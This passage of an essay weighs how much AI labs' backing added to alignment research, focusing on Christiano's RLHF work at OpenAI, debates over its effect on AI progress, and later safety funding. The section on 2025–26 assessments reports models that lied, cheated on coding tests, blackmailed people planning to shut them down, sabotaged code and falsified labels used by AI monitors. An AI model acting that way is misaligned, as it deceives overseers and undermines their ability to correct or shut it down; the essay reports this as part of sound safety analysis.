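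When a participant in the 2021 session asked Christiano which of his work he was most proud of, he gave two candidates. One was making RLHF more practical and getting people at OpenAI excited about it. The other was the line of theory that led from approval-directed agents to iterated amplification, then to a clear picture of its limits and to his next project. He started this theoretical work before OpenAI and continued it through his time there.

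Christiano's theoretical work probably moved more slowly than it would have otherwise. He told TIME that his natural strength was "definitely" theoretical research, yet he spent four years working largely on experiments and later managing a team. In the 2021 session he said he would have been better at either theory or applied work if he had concentrated on it. He had generally expected to go back to theory and thought, for several reasons, that OpenAI was not the best place to do it.

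Working with real systems also taught him which assumptions about machine learning are reasonable in practice, and he said it had made him a lot better at connecting theory to them. A theorist who had spent the same years at a university might have proved more theorems about unrealistic systems. He had also learned to begin with small, simple cases where he could find errors, and how to run a team. These skills were useful for his later plans, since he wanted ARC to find algorithms that labs could adopt.

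OpenAI's support reduced the value of Christiano's research if he would otherwise have produced theory that was better than his work there, even if no other employer could have made the GPT-3 experiments possible. He knew theory was his strength when he chose the experiments, so he presumably expected them to be worth doing instead.

### Why he stayed and why he left

Christiano said in 2021 that he had spent a lot of time at OpenAI largely because he wanted to help start a serious effort to apply alignment methods to the most advanced models. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humanity would fail at alignment because people did a poor job under pressure, even if the problem was not extremely hard, and that teams with practical experience would make this less likely. If alignment did require big new ideas, he thought someone inside the labs would still have to test and adopt them.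 Two years later, he told TIME that experimental alignment research had not been well developed, and that at OpenAI he could help it get started and implement some very basic things.

This supports Pace, because a researcher working alone could not have built such a team inside a lab. In spring 2021, after leaving OpenAI, Christiano reported that his team still existed under Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, and that OpenAI had started other similar efforts. Not all of this was due to Christiano, since he became manager only after the researcher Geoffrey Irving left. The benefit also may not have continued indefinitely, since *The New Yorker* reported that OpenAI later dissolved two teams concerned with long-term safety.

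Christiano said he would likely have left OpenAI earlier if Irving's departure had not made him responsible for the alignment team. So for part of his four years there, he stayed in a job he would probably otherwise have left to work on theory, though he did not say for how long. His own research probably suffered, but the team gained a manager who understood its work.

Christiano said he left OpenAI mainly because he wanted to do conceptual and theoretical research again. Many of the people he talked to there were also leaving, and he told TIME that several of his collaborators left to found Anthropic around the same time. This made OpenAI less useful to him and gave him more reason to work with people elsewhere. Some of what looked like OpenAI's support was therefore the benefit of working with particular colleagues, who might have gathered at another organisation if OpenAI had not existed.

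Christiano was still on good terms with OpenAI when he gave his account. He declined to speak for others who had left, and he said his view that it was a good time to change the team's management might have been a rationalisation. But he also admitted that OpenAI was a poor place for his theoretical work, which does not flatter his former employer, and his explanation did not change between 2021 and 2023.

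### ARC and later roles

In *Announcing the alignment research center*, Christiano (2021) said he was now working on ARC full-time, less than four months after leaving OpenAI. He planned to hire perhaps two researchers that year and expected the first to work on the same kind of theory as he did. ARC could start with little money. By July 2022 it had received just over $260,000 from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Alignment Research Center*.

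Christiano returned to theory easily, which suggests that he had not needed a lab for it. But he may not have been able to start ARC as easily in 2017. By 2021 he had led a team, helped develop a prominent method and become much better known, partly because of OpenAI. ARC is therefore better evidence of what he could do after the company's support than of what he would have done without it.

By 2023, ARC was testing AI models for dangerous capabilities as well as doing theoretical research, and had evaluated systems for OpenAI and Anthropic. When TIME asked whether his relationships with the two labs had made this possible, Christiano said they would have been interested anyway because the argument for such tests was strong, but acknowledged that good relationships had made it "particularly easy". His years as an OpenAI employee had probably helped, and a research grant from a charity would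 have been less likely to give him the same connections.

Christiano later moved into government, and in 2024 he described himself as head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, and his MATS profile also lists him as executive director of ARC.

He returned to OpenAI in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across the organisation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the charity and the company, but the Foundation said he would only be a non-voting observer on the company's board. In his government role, he will take no part in matters related to OpenAI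 or in any model evaluations.

Christiano's seat on the board gives him formal authority over the safety of a lab, which few alignment researchers have ever had. The seat may be a long-term effect of OpenAI hiring him in 2017, but OpenAI might well have wanted a leading researcher with government experience even if he had never worked there. He has not been on the board long enough for anyone to judge what difference he makes.

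### Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant

While Christiano worked at OpenAI, some of its money came from Open Philanthropy, which now calls itself Coefficient Giving. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy published its recommendation of a grant to OpenAI, then still a non-profit, of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and that the funder responded by proposing a broader partnership.

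Under this arrangement Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage alignment research wherever it looked promising. Open Philanthropy expected to achieve more through this partnership than by only funding OpenAI's work. It wanted to increase safety research inside and outside the company, partly by improving career options for leading thinkers who wanted to do it.

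Christiano had joined full-time by January, so the grant does not explain why OpenAI first employed him, unless the company was already counting on the money. The grant ran for most of his time there, though. OpenAI had 45 people, most of whom did not work on safety, so $10 million a year could probably have paid its entire safety staff. But this was general support, which OpenAI could spend as it chose. It may have paid for Christiano's engineers or allowed OpenAI to spend more of its other income on making AI more capable.

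Pace's comparison between OpenAI and the support available elsewhere is harder to make if a charity, Open Philanthropy, paid for some of what OpenAI provided. But Open Philanthropy could not necessarily have replaced OpenAI by funding Christiano directly, because a grant would have given him time and perhaps some staff, but not access to GPT-3. The charity supported OpenAI partly because it thought organisations at the forefront of AI would be essential for creating an environment in which people could do technical safety research.

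Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties among the people involved. Christiano and Dario Amodei, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two most suitable organisations for such a partnership. It also discussed the grant with its advisers, but did not name the ones it consulted.

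These ties make it difficult to separate OpenAI's contribution from Christiano's. OpenAI gave him resources, but it may have received some of its funding because his presence helped persuade Open Philanthropy that OpenAI was worth supporting. The ties do not show that the grant was a bad decision, and Open Philanthropy might have learned more about OpenAI through them than it could have from a formal application.

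Some people thought the money would have done more good elsewhere. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hoffman criticised the funder for making its largest grant ever to buy a seat on OpenAI's board. He expected a form of crowding out, in which OpenAI would draw attention and resources away from groups like MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute and make it harder for them to raise money in the long run. He thought these groups were working more directly on the safety of superintelligent AI.

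Open Philanthropy kept funding those groups. MIRI's April newsletter reported that Open Philanthropy had awarded $2 million to the Future of Humanity Institute, and that October Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million over three years for MIRI in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. OpenAI's grant was eight times as large over the same length of time. The MIRI grant is evidence against a sudden loss of funding, but it doesn't show whether MIRI would have received more if OpenAI had received less. It does show that Open Philanthropy was funding theoretical alignment research outside the labs while Christiano was working at OpenAI.

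### Chris Olah

Pace's other example, Chris Olah, had a different relationship with AI labs. He was already at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, when he and Christiano helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. The following year he and Shan Carter proposed Distill, a journal for clear explanations of machine learning. He later led the Clarity team at OpenAI, then left to help found Anthropic.

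Olah studies the inner workings of neural networks, a field known as interpretability. The Clarity team's best-known work examined InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google researchers had built and published. Outsiders could download this network, so the team did not need private access to a model, as Christiano's GPT-3 experiments did. OpenAI mainly contributed salaries, computing, engineers and the freedom to spend years on a question without an obvious product.

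Google could have provided most of these things too. If Olah had stayed there, he would probably have continued with interpretability, though perhaps with a smaller team or less control over its direction. His move suggests that he expected OpenAI to suit him better, which is some evidence for Pace, but only about the difference between two labs. Christiano's work at Berkeley and ARC suggests what he could do without a lab, whereas Olah went from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic.

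The value of the difference is also hard to judge from the work's reception at the time. In 2021 Christiano thought there was a modest chance that interpretability research inspired by work like the Clarity team's would one day reveal a serious problem in a trained model, and that people would change course and survive as a result. If that happened, even a small improvement in Olah's research from working at OpenAI instead of Google could have been very valuable.

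## Was the supported research good for alignment?

A lab can make a lot of research happen and still do harm if that research is harmful. In the first worked example of the formula for D, the supported work was worth 10 units and the lab's support was worth 4.9. If the same work had done 10 units of harm, the support would have been worth −2.7, even after counting the good that another funder did with its freed money. If Christiano's research was harmful, any evidence that he couldn't have found the same help elsewhere would count against OpenAI.

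RLHF is the best test because it has probably had larger effects than anything else Christiano worked on at OpenAI, and people disagree about whether those effects were good. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains how the same method can make a model both safer and easier to sell. If raters consistently reward harmless answers, the model becomes more likely to give them. Training it to be helpful also makes it more usable, because a model that has only been pretrained to predict text behaves erratically and follows instructions badly.

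### Christiano's defence

Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He started from a view he had held since 2015, that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to train it to act in ways people rate highly. People would rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems.

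He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it could overpower its overseers, when it would be too late to correct it. The remedies that interested him, such as iterated amplification, also required systems to learn from people's slow and expensive judgements. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought learning from human judgements was impractical for more ordinary reasons, so they had no interest in remedies for its deeper problems.

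RLHF was supposed to get past that obstacle. Once a basic version worked, researchers could learn from its failures and more easily persuade others that the remaining problems were real. Christiano also thought the work would teach people how to turn alignment theory into working systems. He had hoped to finish a version for language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of amplification by the end of that year, but he later judged both estimates too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5.

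Christiano thought someone would have built RLHF anyway, because it would have become more valuable to companies as language models improved. He gave the example of John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after GPT-3, so in Christiano's view he would obviously have tried RLHF or something equally good. Christiano thought people would have done without RLHF only if cruder methods had worked just as well.

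He thought his effect on the pace of AI was small because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people who advance AI and aren't trying to speed it up. In a footnote added much later, he made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI the most, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he may have sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days, but both are his guesses about his own work.

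Christiano argues that holding RLHF back would also have done harm, because people would have underestimated what language models could do, and progress would have come later and more suddenly. He expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he would rather reach that point gradually. One reader answered that it would be better still to wait and then decide not to rush. That would be better only if somebody had the power to make and enforce that decision.

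Critics also said that RLHF hides a model's faults, because it trains away behaviour that looks bad and leaves behaviour that is bad but looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or with deliberately weak overseers, to produce realistic failures to study. This answers the criticism well for researchers who control the training, but less well for outside researchers who can only send prompts to the finished product.

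### The $10 billion reply

Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, was baffled that Christiano called RLHF unimportant to AI companies' income just after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. In his view, ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and most of that effect was due to RLHF. He also doubted that others had been about to develop RLHF, since the only other lab with its own system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded.

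Christiano gave other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to the public, made it easy to use, and released it when few people realised how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training the model on examples of good conversations, without reinforcement learning, would have had a very similar effect. The public would have noticed the improvement eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, so it made more sense to ask how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, than to count the whole $10 billion as new.

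He also objected that crediting GPT-3, Google's decisions, Microsoft's money and everything else just as generously would make the effects add up to far more than the total. He later withdrew part of this objection. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent events could each push it up or down by $10 billion without contradiction.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less once they compared figures. Using a very broad definition, Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano said he would probably accept that. They then estimated how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of the extra $10 billion.

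| Cause | Whose estimate | Powerful AI arrives sooner by |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work at OpenAI, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| 2% to 5% more investment in a single year | Christiano | Less than a week |
| 2% to 5% more investment overall | Christiano | One to two weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | One to four weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT | Habryka | Eight to 16 weeks |

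Habryka's figure was higher partly because he thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards human-level AI than other AI investment, and so would speed it up three to five times as much. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, so by his estimates RLHF brought human-level AI one to four months closer.

Christiano and Habryka had little evidence about how much RLHF contributed to the product. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which the company had trained on highly rated examples, and text-davinci-003, which it had trained with RLHF. Comparisons he had seen showed a real but modest difference. Habryka answered with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that became notorious for its hostile replies. Some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka concluded that a company needed RLHF to make a product it could sell.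 But text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA were trained without RLHF and didn't repeat themselves the way Sydney did, so Microsoft may have trained Sydney badly.

Habryka was probably closer to the truth about the product. Average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to how a model behaves when thousands of people try to provoke it, and large companies worry a great deal about that. RLHF has also remained in use. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls it the foundational alignment technique of the current era and says all the leading labs use it. They would have little reason to pay for it if training on example conversations worked nearly as well. Their demand for it also supports Christiano's claim that somebody else would have developed it.

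### Does "it would have happened anyway" rescue the defence?

Another commenter argued to Christiano that his work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or was harmful, because it made AI more capable. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently matters a lot, and is the main effect anyone has in most of science. If his work did cause harm, one would still have to weigh the harm against the benefits.

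This reply is correct, but it gives up some of the protection that "it would have happened anyway" seemed to offer. Suppose that RLHF does B units of good and H units of harm, and that shares r and s of the good and the harm would have occurred without Christiano. His net effect is then

B(1 − r) − H(1 − s)

With invented values of 10 for the good (B) and 12 for the harm (H), the result is −2 if none of either would have happened anyway. If 90% of both would have happened anyway, the result is −0.2, which is a much smaller net harm. The result is positive only if a larger share of the harm than of the good would have happened anyway. For example, it is 0.8 if those shares are 80% for the good (r) and 90% for the harm (s).

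Christiano gave a reason to expect such a difference. His team worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and he thought product teams would have developed it by the time it was. If he was right, the early work gave safety researchers several extra years with the method and gave companies very little. He also thought early work by safety researchers could steer people towards a cleaner and more flexible method than they would have chosen in a hurry.

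Christiano's favourite objection to his own argument is that most of the research meant to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only with later models. He had expected experiments on debate and splitting up hard tasks to become interesting with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, but he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. This weakens his argument, because safety researchers could have waited for others to build RLHF and spent those years on ideas that worked at a smaller scale. The early start still had real benefits, though smaller than the ones he had planned for. It produced experienced people and a team inside OpenAI, and Christiano believes that it led labs to adopt RLHF sooner.

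Habryka also remembered that before ChatGPT, people who worked on RLHF told him that RLHF wouldn't matter much commercially and that it might well not happen without them. If they were right about the second point, they can't now excuse the harm by saying that someone else would have done the work.

The harm from speeding up AI also depends on which weeks are lost. Christiano thought that bringing ChatGPT's public impact forward by a week did no major harm, because the world of 2018 did little in a week to reduce the risks of AI. His argument holds if everything after ChatGPT happened a week earlier, since the lost week then comes from the quiet period before it. If ChatGPT made companies race each other afterwards, the lost weeks come from a later period, when far more people work on alignment and have better models to study. Habryka's worry about Google and Microsoft was of this second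 kind, and it seems more important than the exact dollar amount.

### Christiano's own list of possible harms

Speeding up AI isn't the only way in which alignment research can backfire. In his 2021 question-and-answer session, a participant asked Christiano to imagine that, a hundred years later, his research had clearly been bad for the long-term future, and to explain what had happened. He gave five possibilities, roughly from the most plausible to the least:

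1. He crowds out people who would have done better work or more of it. They may feel obliged to engage with his writing, find the field confused and its standards sloppy, or assume that the problem is under control. He might also get credit for ideas that others would have developed further.
2. He persuades people of conclusions that turn out to be wrong.
3. He lends social cover to irresponsible projects that want to look as if they contribute to alignment, which makes them harder to block.
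4. He convinces people to worry less about alignment, so they invest less in it.
5. His alignment work brings dangerous AI closer, either because developers need the techniques to build such systems or because the techniques promise to make them profitable.

The argument about RLHF is almost entirely about the fifth item, but a lab's support could make several of the others worse. The crowding out in the first item comes from one person's ideas taking up too much of a small field's attention, not from grants. An employer that gives that person a team and a famous model to work with makes their ideas more prominent, whether or not they are the best available. The third item applies to the support as much as to the research, because a company can point to the respected safety researchers it pays when others want to restrain it.

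Nobody seems to have measured any of these effects, and people who never entered a field would be hard to count. Christiano was not very worried by the list. He thought that when people make a serious effort to do good, the chance that their work doesn't matter is usually a bigger concern than the chance that it does harm. Even if he had tried to advance AI full-time, he would have been a small part of that effort, but he was a much larger part of the effort to make it safe.

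A participant objected that if safety researchers understand something important about AI that most of the field has missed, they could advance the field out of proportion to their numbers. RLHF looks like an example. Christiano says that before 2017 most researchers considered learning from human judgements impractical. Their doubts make it less likely that someone else would have developed the method at nearly the same time, so Christiano deserves more of both the credit and the blame for it.

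### Theory and experiments

Support for theory is more likely than support for experiments on current models to produce research that would not otherwise exist. A company has a clear incentive to stop its chatbot from making racist remarks, and it keeps much of the benefit when it succeeds. It has little incentive to pay for theory that may matter only for much more powerful systems, because every other developer could use the results for free. If outside support pays for experiments a company would have done anyway, the company has more money left for capabilities.

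Experiments with large models are the research to which labs can add the most, but also the research they have the most reason to do themselves. This makes it harder to give labs credit for their support.

Theory isn't necessarily the better investment, since it may turn out to be irrelevant to the systems people build, and nobody can check this early on. If it is relevant, it could also provide the last result needed to make a dangerous system look safe enough to sell. The value of research also depends on how hard the problem is. If safety is all or nothing, extra research is most valuable when researchers could narrowly succeed or fail. If they are very far from a solution, the same work adds almost no safety but may give a company the confidence to deploy its system. If failures instead come in degrees, almost any improvement helps.

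Some people in these debates concluded that safety researchers should have left RLHF to product teams and studied the problems RLHF can't solve. Christiano thought the two kinds of work were harder to separate than this, because the more ambitious methods use RLHF as a component. Evidence from the past two years helps test his view.

### Assessments from 2025 and 2026

Labs now use several successors to RLHF. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Constitutional AI has a model criticise or compare answers using human-written principles, which reduces the need for human raters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, points out that all these methods optimise a stand-in for what developers want. When the score on the stand-in improves, behaviour can improve, stay the same or get worse,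 so one has to measure behaviour separately.

RLHF has well-known weaknesses. *Position* (2025), a paper on the trade-offs in RLHF, reports that raters tend to reward flattering answers and that training amplifies this tendency. It also describes models that favour majority opinions or find loopholes in their reward. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* adds that a model's safety training is fairly easy to remove, for instance by training the model further. Christiano had expected some of these failures, particularly those caused by human error, and wanted RLHF to expose them so that people would work on them.

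There are also signs of progress. Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's team at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that he had been nervous a year earlier. Developers were using much more reinforcement learning, and the resulting models lied, cheated on coding tests and, in experiments, blackmailed people who planned to shut them down. Anthropic's models then improved markedly within six months, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. In Anthropic's tests, fairly simple additions to the training data reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost zero.

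Leike was judging his own employer's products. His main measure, which he called very imperfect, used one AI system to provoke misbehaviour and another to judge it. Anthropic has since published four case studies in which frontier models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified the labels that AI monitors rely on. So models still misbehave in other situations, even though they have improved on known tests.

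Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, from May 2026, explains where ordinary RLHF fell short. Most of the alignment training for the company's Claude 4 models was RLHF on chat conversations, with no examples of a model using tools to act on its own. This had been enough for earlier models. Anthropic now thinks that the models' bad behaviour came mostly from pretraining and that the safety training had gaps. Researchers had previously suspected that the training was rewarding the behaviour by accident. The company has since trained its models on documents about its principles for Claude and on a wider range of situations.

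Pretraining is also partly why models behave well. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that models trained on human text come to understand human values "fairly innately". If so, aligning models with RLHF was easier than people expected in 2017, and a cruder method might have achieved more than Habryka thought. But Anthropic's finding suggests that Claude also learned to blackmail people from the same human text. Understanding human values didn't make the model act on them, so the developers still needed some form of further training.

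The method's longer-term value depends on whether it leads to ways of supervising systems that people can no longer check themselves. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models have passed the level at which human supervision alone is reliable, yet alignment has continued to improve, partly because developers can use models to monitor other models. It also argues that this improvement is too slow for the growing stakes. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, described most current language models as "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but he told Transformer that overseeing systems smarter than people would be the crucial test.

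These assessments are strong evidence that RLHF did more than hide alignment problems. Developers have found serious failures in models trained this way and fixed some of them with more training of a similar kind, much as Christiano hoped. But the methods that improved behaviour in 2025 came years after his early work, from companies with strong commercial reasons to want reliable products, so the value of RLHF today is a poor measure of what OpenAI added by supporting him in 2017.

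His early start would be worth much more if it helped researchers supervise AI on tasks too hard for people to judge, which was always his purpose. OpenAI still had that ambition in 2022. Leike's *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* described a strategy of perfecting RLHF, using AI to help people evaluate other AI, and eventually automating alignment research. The results so far are mixed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, told Transformer that basic methods of this kind had worked better than he expected. Leike reported that Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and had made little progress, for reasons it didn't really understand.

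## Would someone else have paid?

A lab that pays for good research adds little if a charity or a government would otherwise have paid for it. In the formula for D, *a* is the chance that this would have happened. For grants, *a* can be estimated because many funders publish what they give. Since 2023, alignment funding from other sources has grown much faster than the labs' own grants, so a lab's grant is probably easier to replace than it used to be. This is more true for well-known organisations than for newcomers.

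### Lab programmes since 2023

In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for outside research, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google (*Superalignment Fast Grants*). Universities, non-profits and individual researchers could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million to work on aligning AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline, which is very quick for a research grant. In May 2024 it dissolved the Superalignment team, which the programme was named after.

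Labs were also pooling money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* describes a fund of more than $10 million for independent researchers, financed by those companies and by philanthropists such as Schmidt Sciences (a charity co-founded by Eric Schmidt) and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first, but it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. According to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent bottlenecks.

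The newest programme funds research on how AI agents built by different organisations interact. In *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), Google DeepMind offers up to $10 million together with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British research agency ARIA and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Applicants could request up to $300,000 for exploratory work or up to $1 million for more ambitious projects. At those maximums, the full fund would pay for ten large projects or 33 small ones. Applications closed on 8 August 2026, and the partners planned to announce the awards in the autumn.

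The partners have not published how much each is paying, so Google's share could be most of the $10 million or a small part of it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* explains that individual partners may fund specific projects and attach their own conditions. Google could therefore choose to fund the best proposal, but its money would still add only the weakest of the funded proposals, because without Google the other partners would presumably have paid for the best one and dropped weaker ones.

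One of the fund's selection criteria is "philanthropic fit", under which the partners ask whether some failure of markets, coordination or incentives makes commercial interests unlikely to solve the problem. This should screen out research that companies would have done anyway, a possibility that was a serious difficulty with crediting OpenAI for RLHF. It doesn't screen out research that another charity would have funded.

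Schmidt or Schmidt Sciences has contributed to all three of these programmes and to The Alignment Project, so each already had at least one funder that might have replaced the lab's money. If Google DeepMind had stayed out of the multi-agent fund, the remaining partners might have made up the difference or run a smaller fund. A lab's involvement may also have drawn in Schmidt's money, in which case the lab deserves some credit for it. That credit is probably small, because Schmidt Sciences already had its own programmes on trustworthy AI and AI agents and would likely have spent the money on something similar.

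### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has promised the largest sum of anyone connected with a lab, though it used to give much less. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that OpenAI's non-profit listed expenses of $51 million in 2018 and only $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI set up its for-profit business. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million. According to the Observer, this included two safety grants, $1 million to the AI Safety Fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research. Together they made up about a quarter of the year's total.

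That changed after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the reorganisation left the Foundation with shares in the company worth about $130 billion. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for four programmes: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and communities (*Update on the OpenAI Foundation*).

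One of these programmes, AI resilience, includes alignment research as part of its work on model safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the programme and divides it into biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. He wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of grants across the programme. Alignment research would have to share model safety's portion of that money with independent testing and industry standards.

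Nobody outside the OpenAI Foundation can say how much alignment research has received. On 1 October 2026, the Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) named all 163 community organisations that would share $50 million, but the latest news the Foundation offered about AI resilience that day was still Zaremba's essay. If the four areas got equal shares, model safety would receive about $33 million, which is a little over 3% of the $1 billion but more than four times what OpenAI gave to The Alignment Project. The true figure could easily be half or double $33 million.

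The Foundation's priorities have also changed. Zaremba recalled that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical alignment problem. He still calls alignment critical but now considers it only one part of what a good outcome requires. Most of the $1 billion the Foundation is giving away therefore probably won't go to alignment.

Whether this counts as lab support depends partly on the definition. The Foundation is legally a separate charity, but it controls OpenAI, shares its chair with the company and owes its wealth to OpenAI's shares. It makes most sense to count it with the labs, because if OpenAI gave outsiders nothing, the Foundation probably wouldn't give generously either.

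### Coefficient Giving

The labs' main rival as a funder is Coefficient Giving, which made the 2017 grant to OpenAI under its old name, Open Philanthropy. Its spending on technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The charity gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025 and is on track to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026), an interview with the chief executive, Alexander Berger.

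Its grant to Resolution, a new alignment organisation formerly called Sequent, is larger still. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to use AI to speed up theoretical research and careful experiments on alignment, without training large models of its own. Coefficient Giving is its only funder for now, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation.

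The table lists these sums beside the labs' programmes. The rows overlap slightly because some of OpenAI's 2024 giving went into the AI Safety Fund.

| Year | Programme or grant | Amount | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | OpenAI and Eric Schmidt |
| From 2023 | AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million | Four labs and several philanthropists |
| 2024 | Safety grants the Observer names | About $2 million | OpenAI's non-profit |
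| 2024 | Technical AI safety grants | $46 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025 | Technical AI safety grants | $157 million | Coefficient Giving |
| 2025–26 | The Alignment Project, first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | £5.6 million from OpenAI, the rest from governments, charities and other companies |
| 2026 | Multi-agent safety fund | Up to $10 million | Google DeepMind, Google.org and three partners |
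| 2026 | AI resilience grants, including alignment | More than $130 million | OpenAI Foundation |
| 2026 | Grant to Resolution | Up to $160 million | Coefficient Giving |

The first two programmes were worth about $20 million together, a large sum compared with the $46 million that Coefficient Giving spent in 2024. OpenAI's $7.5 million for The Alignment Project was less than 5% of what Coefficient Giving spent in 2025. The grant to Resolution alone could be 21 times as large as OpenAI's contribution.

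Coefficient Giving was also more hesitant in the earlier period. Berger says its technical safety team started slowly in 2024. By early 2025 the team had decided that better AI models were making experiments more useful, and that the field now lacked money and people more than promising lines of research. It invited proposals, simplified its approval process and more than tripled its spending. A researcher who received a Fast Grant in 2024 was therefore less likely to have had another good funding option than someone with a similar proposal a year later.

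A rich funder will not necessarily replace a lab's money, though. Staff have to find the project, judge it and write the grant, and Berger says their time is scarce. Expanding existing grantees and creating new organisations both compete for that time, and he warned in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving's AI spending might not rise dramatically that year as a result. So when a lab turns down an unknown researcher, Coefficient Giving may have plenty of money for her but nobody free to read her proposal. Other funders are more likely to step in for applicants they already know, such as Redwood Research, so lab programmes with open applications probably add most when they reach people those funders don't know.

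Difficulty hiring also limits the field. Coefficient Giving made part of Resolution's grant conditional on hiring, and Resolution says it will pay far more than is usual at non-profits but can't match the shares that labs offer. More money for organisations competing for the same few researchers may change where those people work without producing much more research.

Coefficient Giving's methods also help estimate m, the value of what another funder does with money that a lab frees. Berger writes that the charity has tried to spend so that an additional dollar does about as much good in any of its programmes. If a lab pays for something Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded, the charity can spend the money on a project that only just meets its standard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this project is worth 4 units and the lab's equally expensive project is worth 10. Suppose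 also that Coefficient Giving would certainly have funded the better project just as well, and that the lab had no good alternative use for its money. The lab's grant then adds 4 units, because both projects are funded, for a total of 14 units instead of 10. The lab would have added the same amount by funding the weaker project itself.

A lab therefore adds little by funding projects that every other funder also admires, and more by funding strong projects that others have overlooked or can't support. Berger says many of his charity's best grants were far above its usual standard, but that its staff had to recruit a founder or help build the organisation before there was anything to fund. A lab could do the same, but giving money to a famous organisation is much easier.

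### The Alignment Project

The best-documented case is OpenAI's contribution to The Alignment Project. UK AISI launched the fund with over £15 million and had raised another £12 million by the time it announced the first 60 projects. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, almost half of the new money and 21% of the total. At an average of £450,000 per project, that would cover about 12 of the 60.

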